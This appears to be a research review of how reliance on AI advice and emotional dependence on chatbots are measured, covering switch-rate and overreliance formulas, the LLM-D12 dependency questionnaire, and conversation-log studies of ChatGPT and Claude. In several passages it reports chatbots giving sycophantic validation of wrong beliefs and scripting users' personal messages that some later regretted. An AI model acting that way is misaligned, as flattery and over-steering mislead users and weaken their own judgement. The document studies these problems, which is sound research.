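Questions with two possible answers are simpler, because a person who disagrees with the AI can only switch or stay. The *switch rate* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. It measures how much the advice influenced people, but not whether they were wise to follow it.

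If the researchers know the correct answer, they can separate good switches from bad ones. In this design, a person overrelies by giving up a correct first answer for wrong advice, and underrelies by keeping a wrong first answer despite correct advice. Schemmer and colleagues turn these cases into two ratios:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to follow correct advice / all wrong first answers that met correct advice

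relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept against wrong advice / all correct first answers that met wrong advice

Suppose two people answer a long series of yes-or-no questions with help from the same AI, and each disagrees with it 60 times. For each person, the AI is right in 40 of those disagreements and wrong in 20. The first person switches to the AI's answer in 30 of the 40 disagreements where it is right and 12 of the 20 where it is wrong. The second switches in 38 of the 40 and 4 of the 20.

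| Measure | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | 42 of 60 (70%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Relative AI reliance | 30 of 40 (0.75) | 38 of 40 (0.95) |
| Relative self-reliance | 8 of 20 (0.40) | 16 of 20 (0.80) |
| Underreliance | 10 of 40 (25%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Overreliance | 12 of 20 (60%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Correct final answers | 38 of 60 (63%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |

The two users have the same switch rate but very different judgement. The first switches 75% of the time when the AI is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, so she can hardly tell good advice from bad. She would have got 40 answers right instead of 38 if she had always followed the AI's advice. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Only the second user meets this condition.

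Researchers need both ratios because a person who always follows the AI scores a perfect 1 on the first and 0 on the second. A single combined score can hide this. If an AI is right more often than it is wrong, anything that makes people follow its advice more often will raise the combined score. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But participants who saw explanations overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% without explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

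*To rely or not to rely?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated numbers from images. They did this first alone and then with advice from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The researchers tested three ways to help people rely on the advice more sensibly. Overreliance fell, but appropriate reliance generally did not improve. Participants may have become warier of all the advice, good and bad.

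The ratios are also imprecise for any one person. Schemmer and colleagues' participants got a little over half of their first answers right, so each ratio was based on about four reviews per person, and a single change of mind would move it by about 0.25. With a hundred people in each group, the ratios are precise enough to compare groups, but they are a poor basis for calling a particular participant overreliant.

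### Different formulas for overreliance

Two studies can report quite different rates of overreliance for the same behaviour if they use different formulas. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that used behavioural measures of appropriate reliance, 13 of which reported overreliance. The overreliance formula it lists divides harmful switches by all initial disagreements, including those in which the AI was right. By that formula, the first user in the example has an overreliance rate of 20% (12 of 60) instead of 60%.

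An older approach, used in 10 of the 22 studies, counts every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice, whatever the person's first answer was. Suppose the first user also answered ten questions on which she and the AI made the same mistake, and kept her answers. By this measure, her overreliance is 22 out of 30, or 73%. Readers comparing overreliance between studies therefore have to check which answers each denominator includes.

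Schemmer and colleagues leave out these shared mistakes because nobody can tell whether the AI influenced an answer that never changed. That is a fair reason, but leaving them out excludes the situation in which sycophancy might do the most damage, when a user is wrong, the chatbot assures her that she is right, and she stops looking for a better answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. Another scheme that Raees and Papangelis describe includes shared mistakes and labels them "detrimental reliance", but that label is accurate only if the AI contributed to the mistake.

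A control group could show whether an AI's agreement stops people from correcting a wrong answer. Researchers would ask this group the same question twice with no advice in between. Suppose that 30% of the people in it whose first answer was wrong corrected it, but only 10% did so when an AI had agreed with their wrong answer. The AI's agreement would then have prevented a correction in about 20 of every 100 such cases. A control group is easy to add to an experiment, and it would make the design much more useful for studying chatbots that tend to agree with people.

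### Trust scores in place of behaviour

Some studies measure reliance only through self-reports, with no measure of behaviour. Of the 71 studies that Eckhardt and colleagues reviewed, 10 (14%) measured reliance with survey questions, and most of those 10 used no other measure. Participants typically rated how far they agreed with a statement such as "I relied on the AI suggestion in the previous task", although one study measured their intention to accept recommendations instead. Because such questions can be about reliance itself, the 14% is only a rough guide to how many studies measured trust and called it reliance. Raees and Papangelis's review can't provide a better estimate because it included only studies with a behavioural measure, though 20 of its 22 studies also collected ratings such as confidence or trust.

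Researchers have also made the reverse mistake of using weight of advice to measure trust. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) reports that several studies of explainable AI, meaning AI that gives reasons for its outputs, had done this. Someone who follows a system she distrusts would have a high weight of advice despite her low trust.

Self-reported reliance is loosely related to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment that measured "subjective reliance" with a scale of trust and intentions. People's scores had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendations, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in that behaviour. People with higher scores also made more use of the AI's explanations, while people who consulted the underlying evidence tended to have lower scores.

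Schemmer and colleagues' hotel experiment suggests that trust surveys can miss differences in how people use advice. Average trust in the AI was almost the same with explanations as without, at 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale. But participants who saw explanations took up correct advice after a wrong first answer 39% of the time, compared with 30% for the others. That difference was on the edge of statistical significance, so it may not hold up.

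*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how well people use generative AI, recommends distinguishing between reliance, trust and dependency. It describes a three-item trust scale that responds to changes in how trustworthy a system is and predicts whether people intend to rely on it. Such a scale can help show whether people notice that a system has become worse. But no trust scale can show that a person used good judgement, which depends on whether their trust matches the evidence and their actions suit the risk.

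### What changes in an open-ended chat

Many people ask a chatbot for advice because they haven't made up their minds, so researchers have no first answer to record. Ibrahim and colleagues, in their work on overreliance, point out that a conversation also lacks a clear moment when advice is given. Suppose a woman asks "should I take the job?" and the chatbot asks whether she cares more about pay or about time with her family. She says time, talks it over for a while, and turns the job down. The chatbot's question may have determined her decision even though it never recommended anything.

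When a chatbot gives advice, it often gives several pieces at once. It may argue for both options, or recommend one with so many conditions that either choice would be consistent with the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether a user has relied on a chatbot if she accepts its argument but rejects its recommendation. A switch rate records only whether she changed her choice to match the recommendation, so it misses her acceptance of the argument.

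Researchers have suggested several measures for longer exchanges. For writing or programming, they can compare a user's draft with the final version and count how much of the AI's text remains. They can also follow a conversation turn by turn to see whether an early suggestion shapes what comes later, or record whether users open the sources that a chatbot cites. Comparing texts won't help much with a decision about a job, because there is no draft to compare. Turn-by-turn tracking is more promising, but asking users for their opinion after every reply may make them more deliberate than they would be at home.

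The lack of a correct answer is a separate problem that affects only some of the measures. Weight of advice and the switch rate need a first answer and a piece of advice, but not a correct answer, so they work for questions of taste or ethics. Eckhardt and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose which patient should receive a donor kidney, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. Researchers can count the switches even though several choices are defensible, but they can't compute the two ratios or call any switch overreliance without deciding which patient should have received the kidney.

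Most studies have avoided questions that have no objectively correct answer. Across 71 studies, Eckhardt and colleagues counted 64 uses of tasks with an objectively correct answer and 10 of subjective tasks. Some of the answers treated as correct are questionable. In experiments on lending, a participant who approves a loan is counted as wrong if the borrower later defaults, but people often default because of events that nobody could have predicted from the application. Raees and Papangelis find that research has barely explored how to measure reliance on generative AI, whose answers often have no fixed standard of correctness.

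### Substitutes for a first answer and a correct one

The closest substitute for a first answer is a stated leaning. Researchers ask the woman before the chat how likely she is to take the job, from 0 to 100, and ask again afterwards. If she goes from 60 to 75, she has moved 15 points. Converting this change into a weight of advice would be a mistake, because a chatbot's reply is seldom a number, and treating "it sounds like a good opportunity" as 100 would be arbitrary. It is safer to report the 15 points and compare them with the change among people who spent the same time thinking alone, since thinking for ten minutes can also change a person's mind.

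Asking people which way they lean before they get advice may affect the result, because people like to be consistent and may be slower to change an answer they have written down. A randomised experiment can avoid the question by varying the chatbot instead. Half of the participants would talk to a chatbot that leans towards accepting an offer, and half to one that leans towards declining. If 60% of the first group and 45% of the second accept, the direction of the advice shifted the choices of about 15 people in every 100. Researchers could hardly do this with real resignations or divorces, so they would have to use smaller decisions or vary something milder, such as whether the chatbot affirms the user or stays neutral.

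Neither method would capture much of a chatbot's effect on the woman who had nearly decided to leave her partner, so researchers would also need to ask how sure she felt and record the date she acted.

A second substitute is to give choices real consequences. Schemmer and colleagues could pay for correct answers because they knew which reviews were fake. When a choice has no correct answer, researchers can carry it out, for example by giving the participant the voucher she picked or sending money to her preferred charity. This gives her a reason to choose what she wants rather than what she thinks the experimenter would like to see. The stakes are still tiny compared with those of a new job. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* examines which of several AI advisers people pick when the advisers' recommendations and values match their own to different degrees, a choice that also needs no correct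 answer. This would also be a natural way to observe validation-seeking, since people who want to hear that they are right should pick the adviser that agrees with them, even when another gives better reasons.

For decisions in ordinary life, researchers can ask people weeks later whether they acted on the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend this kind of delayed follow-up, but often many people don't reply. Suppose 200 people ask a chatbot for advice, 120 answer the follow-up, and 60 of them say they did what it suggested. That is half of those who answered, but the share of all 200 could be between 30% and 70%, depending on what the other 80 did. Even if everyone replied, researchers would need a comparison group to show that the advice caused the action.

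Later regret is the closest substitute for the correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring people's satisfaction with their decisions, along with their mood and stress. Regret at least reflects the person's own standards, which matters when the question is whether to leave a partner or a career. But it is a noisy measure because, like other outcomes, it depends partly on luck. Later conversations with the chatbot can also distort it. A woman who regrets taking a job may tell the chatbot so, and a sycophantic one will assure her that she chose well. That comfort would lower her regret score and make the original advice look better than it was. Researchers who use regret to judge advice should therefore also ask whether people went back to the chatbot to talk about the decision.

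## Are emotional and decision dependence one trait or two?

People who say they depend on a chatbot for company are also more likely to say they depend on it for decisions. If a single tendency caused both, researchers could measure it with one score, and whatever reduced one kind of dependence should reduce the other. The evidence so far favours two tendencies that often occur in the same person. But most of it comes from one questionnaire, which measures how people feel about deciding without a chatbot, not what they do with its advice.

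### How the LLM-D12 came to have two halves

*LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) started with 26 statements on four themes: personal relevance (such as feeling understood), one-sided social bonds, productivity, and over-reliance for decisions. In spring 2025, 526 UK adults from Prolific thought of the language model they used most and rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

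The team then dropped 14 statements. Seven were dropped because scores on them did not reliably rise with people's overall scores. All seven were reverse-scored, meaning that disagreement counted towards dependence. The other seven were only weakly related to the factors or overlapped with other statements in ways the factors could not explain. The remaining 12 formed two groups of six.

*Instrumental dependency* includes the items "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions" and "It is my go-to for assistance in decision-making". *Relationship dependency* includes "I share details about my private life with it", "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion" and "It helps me feel less alone, reducing the need to talk to others". The relationship items all come from the social bonds theme, while the instrumental items come from the other three themes.

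Dropping statements that fit neither group makes the groups look more distinct than they were in the original 26 statements. One dropped statement was "It understands me well and provides empathetic answers", which had a loading of only 0.39 and did not clearly belong to either group. The team wrote it to measure a feeling of validation. The LLM-D12 therefore gives no score for validation-seeking, and neither do the scales that measure only emotional dependence.

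### The evidence for two factors

The instrumental and relationship dependency halves are each internally consistent, with alphas of 0.84 and 0.91, but this is little evidence about whether they measure different things. In the Spanish version, all 12 items together have an alpha of 0.89, higher than either of that version's halves alone.

A better test compares a two-factor model with a one-factor model. Yankouskaya and colleagues explored the factor structure in 263 of their participants, then compared the two models in the other 263. They used the chi-square statistic, which measures how much the relationships a model predicts among the items differ from those in the data, so a lower value means a better fit. Chi-square was 133.98 for two factors and 507.74 for one. The two-factor model estimates the correlation between the factors, while the one-factor model in effect sets it to 1. If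 one factor were enough, estimating that correlation would lower chi-square by more than about 4 only one time in 20, but here it lowered chi-square by almost 374.

That result rules out a single factor only in the sense that the correlation isn't exactly 1. In a large enough sample, two factors correlated at 0.9 would also pass. Similar wording probably contributed to the result too. Two of the relationship items begin "It helps me feel less alone", and they have the highest loadings in the questionnaire, at 0.94 and 0.93. People will answer two such similar statements alike however many traits underlie them, and a one-factor model has trouble accounting for that.

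More persuasive evidence comes from how each score relates to other measures. If both halves measured one trait, anything related to that trait should be related to both halves in much the same way. In the UK survey, trust in the model correlated more strongly with instrumental than with relationship dependency, and the difference was too large to attribute to chance. Frequency of use also correlated more strongly with instrumental dependency. Talking aloud to the model was more strongly associated with relationship dependency. People who used both voice and text scored 5.2 points higher on relationship dependency (on a scale from 6 to 36) than people who only typed, but only 2.5 points higher on instrumental dependency.

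### The evidence that they overlap

One standard test of distinctness compares two amounts of variance. A factor should account for more of the variation in its own items than it shares with the other factor. Researchers calculate the first amount, the *average variance extracted*, by squaring each item's loading and taking the average. For the six instrumental items:

(0.499 + 0.511 + 0.324 + 0.515 + 0.605 + 0.569) / 6 = 0.504

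The squared correlation between the two factors is 0.503 (a correlation of about 0.71). Instrumental dependency passes the test by only 0.001, while relationship dependency, at 0.659, passes comfortably. With 263 people, sampling error alone could easily move the squared correlation by several hundredths, so instrumental dependency might well fail if the survey were repeated. The low figure of 0.324 is for an item about feeling more rewarded when completing tasks with the model, which has little to do with decisions.

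Another common measure, the heterotrait–monotrait ratio, gives more support for two traits. It compares the correlations between items from different halves of the scale with the correlations among items in the same half. The ratio was 0.589, well below the usual limit of 0.85. This ratio also estimates the correlation between the two factors, so that correlation in the UK data is either 0.59 or 0.71, depending on the method. The two factors therefore share about 35% or 50% of their variance.

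Rahman, Ali and Yankouskaya (2026), in *Uncovering the Nexus Between Attitudes Toward LLMs and Problematic Dependency on Them*, grouped 526 UK users, apparently the same sample, by the similarity of their answers and found only two groups, which they called dependence-oriented and independence-oriented. If the two kinds of dependence were quite separate, one might expect a third group who relied on a model for company but not for tasks. But the grouping also used people's acceptance and fear of these models, so it may partly reflect enthusiasm for AI.

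The scoring instructions allow researchers to add the two halves into a total. With a correlation of 0.6 or 0.7 between them, a total would lose a lot of information, so it makes more sense to report the two scores separately.

### What the instrumental items leave out

Four of the six instrumental items concern decisions. They cover feeling less confident without the model, feeling uneasy about deciding without it, going to it first, and consulting it on decisions one could make alone. The other two cover losing track of time and enjoying tasks more. None of the six measures whether the person followed the model's advice or whether that advice was right.

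Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about every job offer, feels nervous if she can't, and then usually ignores its answer. She would score high on instrumental dependency despite relying little on the advice. Her brother, who consults a chatbot once a year and does whatever it recommends, would score low. But he would score higher than she would in the experiments that measure switching and weight of advice. A high instrumental dependency score is therefore not evidence of overreliance.

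The relationship items cover loneliness and a reduced need for other people, but not distress when the chatbot is unavailable. The only items about being without the chatbot are in the instrumental half, and they measure feelings. Some of the overlap between the two halves may therefore arise because both measure emotional responses to the same product. The overlap doesn't show that people who depend on a chatbot for comfort are more likely to accept its bad advice.

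### Do other surveys find the same split?

The two-factor structure also held up well in Spanish. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency*, surveyed 386 people in Spain who used a language model almost daily or felt dependent on one. Two factors again fitted much better than one (chi-square difference of 488). The squared correlation between the factors was 0.32, below the average variance extracted for each factor (0.52 and 0.48).

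The separation looks cleaner than in the UK, but the heterotrait–monotrait ratio was slightly higher in Spain, at 0.65. Because the two methods rank the countries differently on overlap, the safest conclusion is that the correlation is around 0.6 or 0.7 in both. The fit of the Spanish two-factor model was also mixed. One measure of misfit was 0.10, and researchers usually want it below 0.08.

Tran and colleagues did not replicate the difference in trust. Trust predicted instrumental dependency slightly better than relationship dependency (coefficients of 0.28 and 0.21), but a gap that small could easily be due to chance. They adjusted for internet addiction, attitudes to AI and enjoyment of effortful thinking, whereas the UK team compared simple correlations, so the results don't flatly contradict each other. Results for device type were more consistent. In both countries, people who mainly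 used a phone scored more than two points higher on relationship dependency than people who mainly used a computer, but the two groups did not clearly differ in instrumental dependency.

In *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model*, Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026) also found support for two factors among 387 users, nearly all university-educated, after removing one item. Liebherr, Yankouskaya and colleagues (2026) found the same structure among 402 German speakers in *Development and validation of the German version of the large language model*. Tran and colleagues report a heterotrait–monotrait ratio of 0.64 for the Arabic version in *Measuring Large Language Models Dependency* (Alshakhsi, Yankouskaya and colleagues, 2026).

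The traits associated with each kind of dependency are less consistent across countries. In Germany, people who enjoyed effortful thinking less scored higher on relationship dependency. In the UK, enjoyment of effortful thinking was weakly linked to instrumental dependency instead, and the Spanish and Turkish surveys found no significant link with either.

All these translations reuse the same statements and share authors with the original study. They show that the statements fall into the same two groups in several languages, but a different set of statements might not. An 18-item scale by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) is therefore a stronger replication. Yankouskaya and colleagues describe it as separating *functional* dependence, which covers efficiency, tasks and support with decisions, from *existential* dependence, which covers identity, managing emotions and companionship. Another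 team, starting from theories of addiction and of trust in computers, thus reached roughly the same division, though the LLM-D12 has no items on identity.

*Unpacking AI Chatbot Dependency* (2025) presents a survey of 354 chatbot users in China, with a model that also has a cognitive and an affective side. In this model, however, they are two routes to one outcome. Cognitive reliance and emotional attachment each predict a single score for chatbot dependency, with standardised coefficients of 0.473 and 0.360, and together they account for 59.2% of its variation. Those figures imply how strongly the two predictors correlate with each other (r):

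0.592 = 0.473² + 0.360² + 2 × 0.473 × 0.360 × r

This gives an r of about 0.70, almost the same as in the UK survey. The study supports the idea of two related tendencies, but its single outcome is hard to interpret because it partly repeats the predictors. One cognitive reliance item is about feeling uneasy without access to chatbots, and one dependency item is about feeling restless or anxious without them.

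### Three explanations for the overlap

**Heavy use, trust or distress may drive both kinds of dependence.** Someone who talks to a chatbot all day has more chances to grow attached to it and to get used to consulting it. Trust could have a similar effect. An anxious person may want both reassurance and help with choices, and the dependence-oriented group in Rahman and colleagues' study reported more depression and anxiety.

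The UK figures limit how much of the overlap such causes can explain. How often, where and how people used the model accounted for 15.9% of the variation in instrumental scores and 19.0% of the variation in relationship scores. Even if exactly the same habits drove both, they could contribute at most √(0.159 × 0.190), or about 0.17, to the correlation between the two scores. Trust, attitudes to AI, internet addiction and enjoyment of thinking accounted for 36% of the variation in instrumental scores and 20% in relationship scores, so the same calculation gives them a maximum contribution of about 0.27.

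The scores themselves probably correlate at 0.5 to 0.6, slightly less than the factors do, because the answers contain random error. If so, usage habits explain at most about a third of the overlap, and the attitudes and traits explain about half. But the survey measured frequency of use only by asking participants to rate it from 0 to 10, and the average rating was 8.5. Because the ratings varied so little, the survey may have understated the effect of heavy use.

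**One kind of dependence may lead to the other.** Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest that people may gradually come to see a reliable tool as a social partner, and that feeling close to a model may in turn lead them to trust it and consult it habitually. A randomised trial has also linked conversations on non-personal topics to emotional dependence. Average answers in the UK survey fit the idea that practical reliance usually comes first. Respondents rated "It is my go-to for assistance in decision-making" 3.9 out of 6 on average, but rated the item about a reduced need to talk to others only 2.1. The averages could be the same if practical reliance were more common but never led to emotional dependence, and a survey taken once can't show which explanation is right.

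The survey method may create some of the overlap between the two scores. People answered both halves in one sitting, on the same six-point scale, and on 11 of the 12 items, agreeing raises the dependence score. A habit of agreeing or disagreeing with everything would therefore raise or lower both scores together.

The Turkish survey shows a sign of this. The one reverse-scored item in the LLM-D12 is about using the model solely as a tool, so strongly disagreeing counts as the most dependent answer. About 30% of the people with the lowest scores on the other relationship items strongly disagreed, compared with 9% of those with the highest. Most likely, some people ticked "strongly disagree" all the way down the page. Coşkun Aslan and colleagues removed the item, partly because reversed wording often causes problems. They also suggest that people may find it hard to separate a chatbot's practical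 and social roles, but that wouldn't explain why the least attached people were more likely to give the most dependent answer.

Yankouskaya and colleagues checked for this kind of bias by testing whether one factor could explain all their measures. The one-factor model fitted badly, and they concluded that there was no severe bias. The statistics they report match a model of seven measures, so they seem to have tested the two subscale totals and five other scales, not the 12 items. A poor fit shows only that survey method doesn't explain all of the relationships between the measures, and the method could still explain a good part of a correlation of 0.6.

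### Data that would separate the explanations

All three explanations could be partly true. Each predicts a different result in studies that go beyond a single survey.

| Explanation | Data needed | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use or trust drives both | Logged use and earlier ratings of trust | The two scores barely correlate among people with similar use and trust |
| One kind leads to the other | Repeated scores, or random assignment to practical use only | A rise in one score regularly comes before a rise in the other, or practical use raises relationship scores |
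| Survey method creates the overlap | Both kinds measured by questionnaire and by behaviour | The two kinds correlate in questionnaires but hardly at all in behaviour |

Repeated surveys would need many participants and several rounds. When 55 people in Turkey retook the questionnaire after a week, their old and new scores on each half correlated at only about 0.70, so much of the weekly change in one person's score is likely to be noise. Random assignment gives a clearer answer. Researchers could give one group a chatbot that only helps with tasks and choices and another group no chatbot, then compare their relationship scores after a few months.

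To test the effect of survey method, researchers could plant wrong advice and count how often each person follows it, then record how the same people cope with a week without their chatbot. Suppose the two questionnaire scores correlate at 0.6, but following the wrong advice and struggling through the week correlate at only 0.1. The difference might come from answering style, or the instrumental items might measure something other than reliance on advice. To check the second explanation, researchers could test whether people with high instrumental scores follow the planted advice more often than people with low ones.

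## What can records of conversations show about each kind of reliance?

Chatbot companies hold millions of conversations in which people asked for comfort or advice on their own initiative. Unlike questionnaires and experiments, these records don't depend on people describing their own habits or acting naturally for a researcher. Companies use language models to label the conversations because there are too many for people to read and many are private. On general-purpose chatbots, the labels suggest that strong emotional attachment is rare and that letting the chatbot make some decisions is several times more common. Both findings depend heavily on what researchers count and how often the labels are wrong.

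### How a language model labels a conversation

A *classifier* is a program that sorts items into categories. Researchers can make one from a language model by giving it a message or a whole conversation, a question about that text, and a fixed list of answers to choose from. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used 25 such classifiers. The question for one of them is whether the chatbot's message contains a pet name such as "honey", and the possible answers are yes, no and unsure.

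The researchers first ran five broad classifiers, which covered loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and potential dependence. If any of these was positive, they ran narrower classifiers for particular behaviours, such as seeking support or expressing affection. Otherwise they counted the narrower ones as negative, which saved a lot of computing because most conversations contained little emotion.

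The broad dependence classifier flags conversations "hinting at dependence on the model for emotional validation or support". A positive label therefore doesn't separate users who want comfort from those who want to hear that they are right. The label is also based only on what the user writes. "I couldn't live without you" might be a serious plea for help or a joke about a spreadsheet, and the meaning must be inferred from the context.

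### Messages, conversations and users

The same behaviour can produce very different rates depending on whether researchers count messages, conversations or users. Suppose ten people each have ten conversations in a week, with ten messages in each conversation. One of them tells the chatbot that she can't cope without it, once in each of four conversations. That is 0.4% of messages, 4% of conversations and 10% of users.

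OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Comparing the two rates gives an idea of how concentrated the behaviour is. If the average user sent 50 messages a week, 1,000 users would send 50,000 messages, of which 15 would show attachment. Those 15 would come from one or two people, at about ten messages each.

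Conversation length can also distort a rate. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 1,000, and one flagged message flags the whole conversation, it will wrongly flag about 1% of ten-message conversations and 18% of 200-message ones. People with long conversations would then look more emotional even if they weren't. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and for their analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use, they had the model label each conversation as a whole so that errors wouldn't add up message by message.

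### Emotional cues in ChatGPT conversations

Phang and colleagues report about 36 million classifications of over 3 million conversations, although they put the number of conversations at over 4 million in their abstract on the MIT Media Lab's website. All the conversations were in English and in Advanced Voice Mode, in which users speak to ChatGPT and hear it reply. One group of users consisted of people who had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day, and the other was a random sample of its users.

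The heavy users triggered every classifier more often than the random sample did, and they triggered some classifiers more than twice as often. But among about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English, most users triggered most classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations. For each classifier, only the top tenth of users showed emotional cues regularly, and a few people showed them in over half of their conversations. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) points out that platform-wide averages can hide such a small group.

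The researchers also compared the labels with survey answers from about 400 users. People who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often, showed more affection and sought more support. This is useful evidence that the labels reflect something users would recognise, though people chose whether to answer the survey. It doesn't show that the labels detect dependence, since a person can consider a chatbot a friend without needing it.

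Logs can also mislead about causes. In a separate sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most classifiers were positive 3 to 10 times as often for voice as for text. This may be because people who want an emotional conversation are more likely to choose voice, rather than because voice makes conversations more emotional. In a trial that assigned people to voice or text at random, ChatGPT's own messages showed more emotional cues in text.

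For each heavy user with at least 14 days of use, the researchers fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations with each cue. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small group of users had rising ones. The logs contain nothing about users' lives that would explain the rise, such as a bereavement or a divorce.

### Tests of whether a model encourages emotional reliance

OpenAI also tests whether its models encourage emotional reliance, which it says includes exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* explains that another language model grades each reply on whether it breaks the company's policy on unhealthy dependence. Because the tests measure only the model's replies, a good score doesn't mean that users depend on it less.

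In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 complied with company policy in 97% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, up from 50% for the version released that August. The company chose conversations likely to produce bad replies, so neither figure measures compliance in ordinary use. Clinicians who compared 507 replies from the new model and the older GPT-4o found 42% fewer undesired replies from the new model.

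The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies across OpenAI's mental health, suicide and emotional reliance tests. This is moderate agreement at best, since they would agree 50% of the time if each approved half of the replies at random. When experts disagree on roughly a quarter of the replies, an automatic grader's score of 97% mainly shows that the model follows OpenAI's own rules well.

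Later models have continued to improve on these tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Live* report gives emotional reliance scores of 0.91 for the voice model GPT-Live-1 and 0.72 for Advanced Voice Mode, measured on synthetic prompts designed to cause failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on an emotional reliance test for users under 18. These tests use different prompts and standards, so their scores can't be combined into one trend.

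OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a method closer to ordinary use. OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and labelled the new replies automatically. It forecast that the share of replies breaking its mental health policy would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02%. It cautioned that automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours.

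A long series of replies can encourage dependence even if each reply is harmless on its own. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* describes new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, which should be better at detecting this. But simulated conversations can't show whether a real user comes back every night.

### Attachment and delegated decisions in Claude conversations

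The most detailed evidence on both kinds of reliance comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They rated each conversation's *disempowerment potential*, or whether it could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They gave separate ratings for attachment and for reliance and dependency, which they treated as conditions that might make such distortion more likely without being harmful in themselves.

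The table summarises the definitions, with approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Level | Attachment | Reliance and dependency | Action distortion potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Pleasant routines, but self-worth doesn't depend on the AI (1 in 150) | Habitual checking, or discomfort without AI (1 in 150) | Seeks input on small decisions but keeps control (1 in 47) |
| Moderate | Strong bond that takes the place of relationships (1 in 450 to 500) | Distress and trouble functioning without AI (1 in 450 to 500) | Regularly hands over some significant decisions (1 in 113) |
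| Severe | Sense of identity bound up with the AI (1 in 1,200) | Cannot function without AI (1 in 2,500) | Hands over many decisions and actions across areas of life (1 in 6,000) |

Attachment is five times as common as action distortion potential at the severe level, but action distortion potential is about four times as common as attachment at the moderate level. Which kind of reliance looks more widespread therefore depends on the level used. The definitions partly explain this difference. A severe rating for action distortion potential requires a user to hand over decisions in many areas of life, but the researchers examined each conversation separately. A woman who asks about her job, her sister and her savings in three separate chats might never receive a severe rating.

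The reliance and dependency category combines reliance for comfort with reliance for decisions, as several questionnaires do. In one group of severe cases, users worried about losing access to Claude, dismissed therapy or family as inadequate, and also asked "should I shower or eat first". Attachment is closer to emotional dependence. In conversations with moderate or severe attachment, users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist or a romantic partner.

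Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as technical work, and Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated the rest. The filter kept almost 90% of conversations with any moderate or severe rating, so the study missed some cases. Over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but that standard is easy to meet on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it whenever people chose "none", "mild" or "moderate".

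About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, the highest rate for any topic. (A chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5%.) The rate for software development was close to zero, and software made up about 40% of all conversations. An overall rate therefore depends heavily on how many programmers use the product, and is a poor measure of the risk to someone who asks about her marriage.

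The most common form of action distortion potential was complete scripting, in which Claude wrote a message for the user to send or a plan to follow. In one group of conversations, users asked Claude what to say to a romantic interest over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude supplied the exact words, emojis and timing, such as "wait 3-4 hours". Users appeared to send the messages with little or no change.

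The researchers found signs that a user had acted against their own values in about 1 in 5,600 conversations (0.018%). In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. They often regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". A language model summarized these cases, and the quotations are illustrative, not exact. Expressions of regret were among the signs used to find the cases, so the study can't show how often people regret sending such messages.

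**Requests for validation.** Conversations also show users seeking validation, which the dependence questionnaires don't score separately. When users handed moral judgements to Claude, they nearly always asked directly for a verdict, with questions like "am I wrong". Severe cases of this made up about 1 in 2,100 conversations. The researchers also found that sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude risked distorting beliefs about reality. In many of these conversations, users sought agreement, received it, and built further claims on it.

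**Approval ratings.** Users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, whether the potential concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted against their values, partly because the researchers had identified these cases by signs of regret. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, so approval is a poor guide to whether a conversation did harm.

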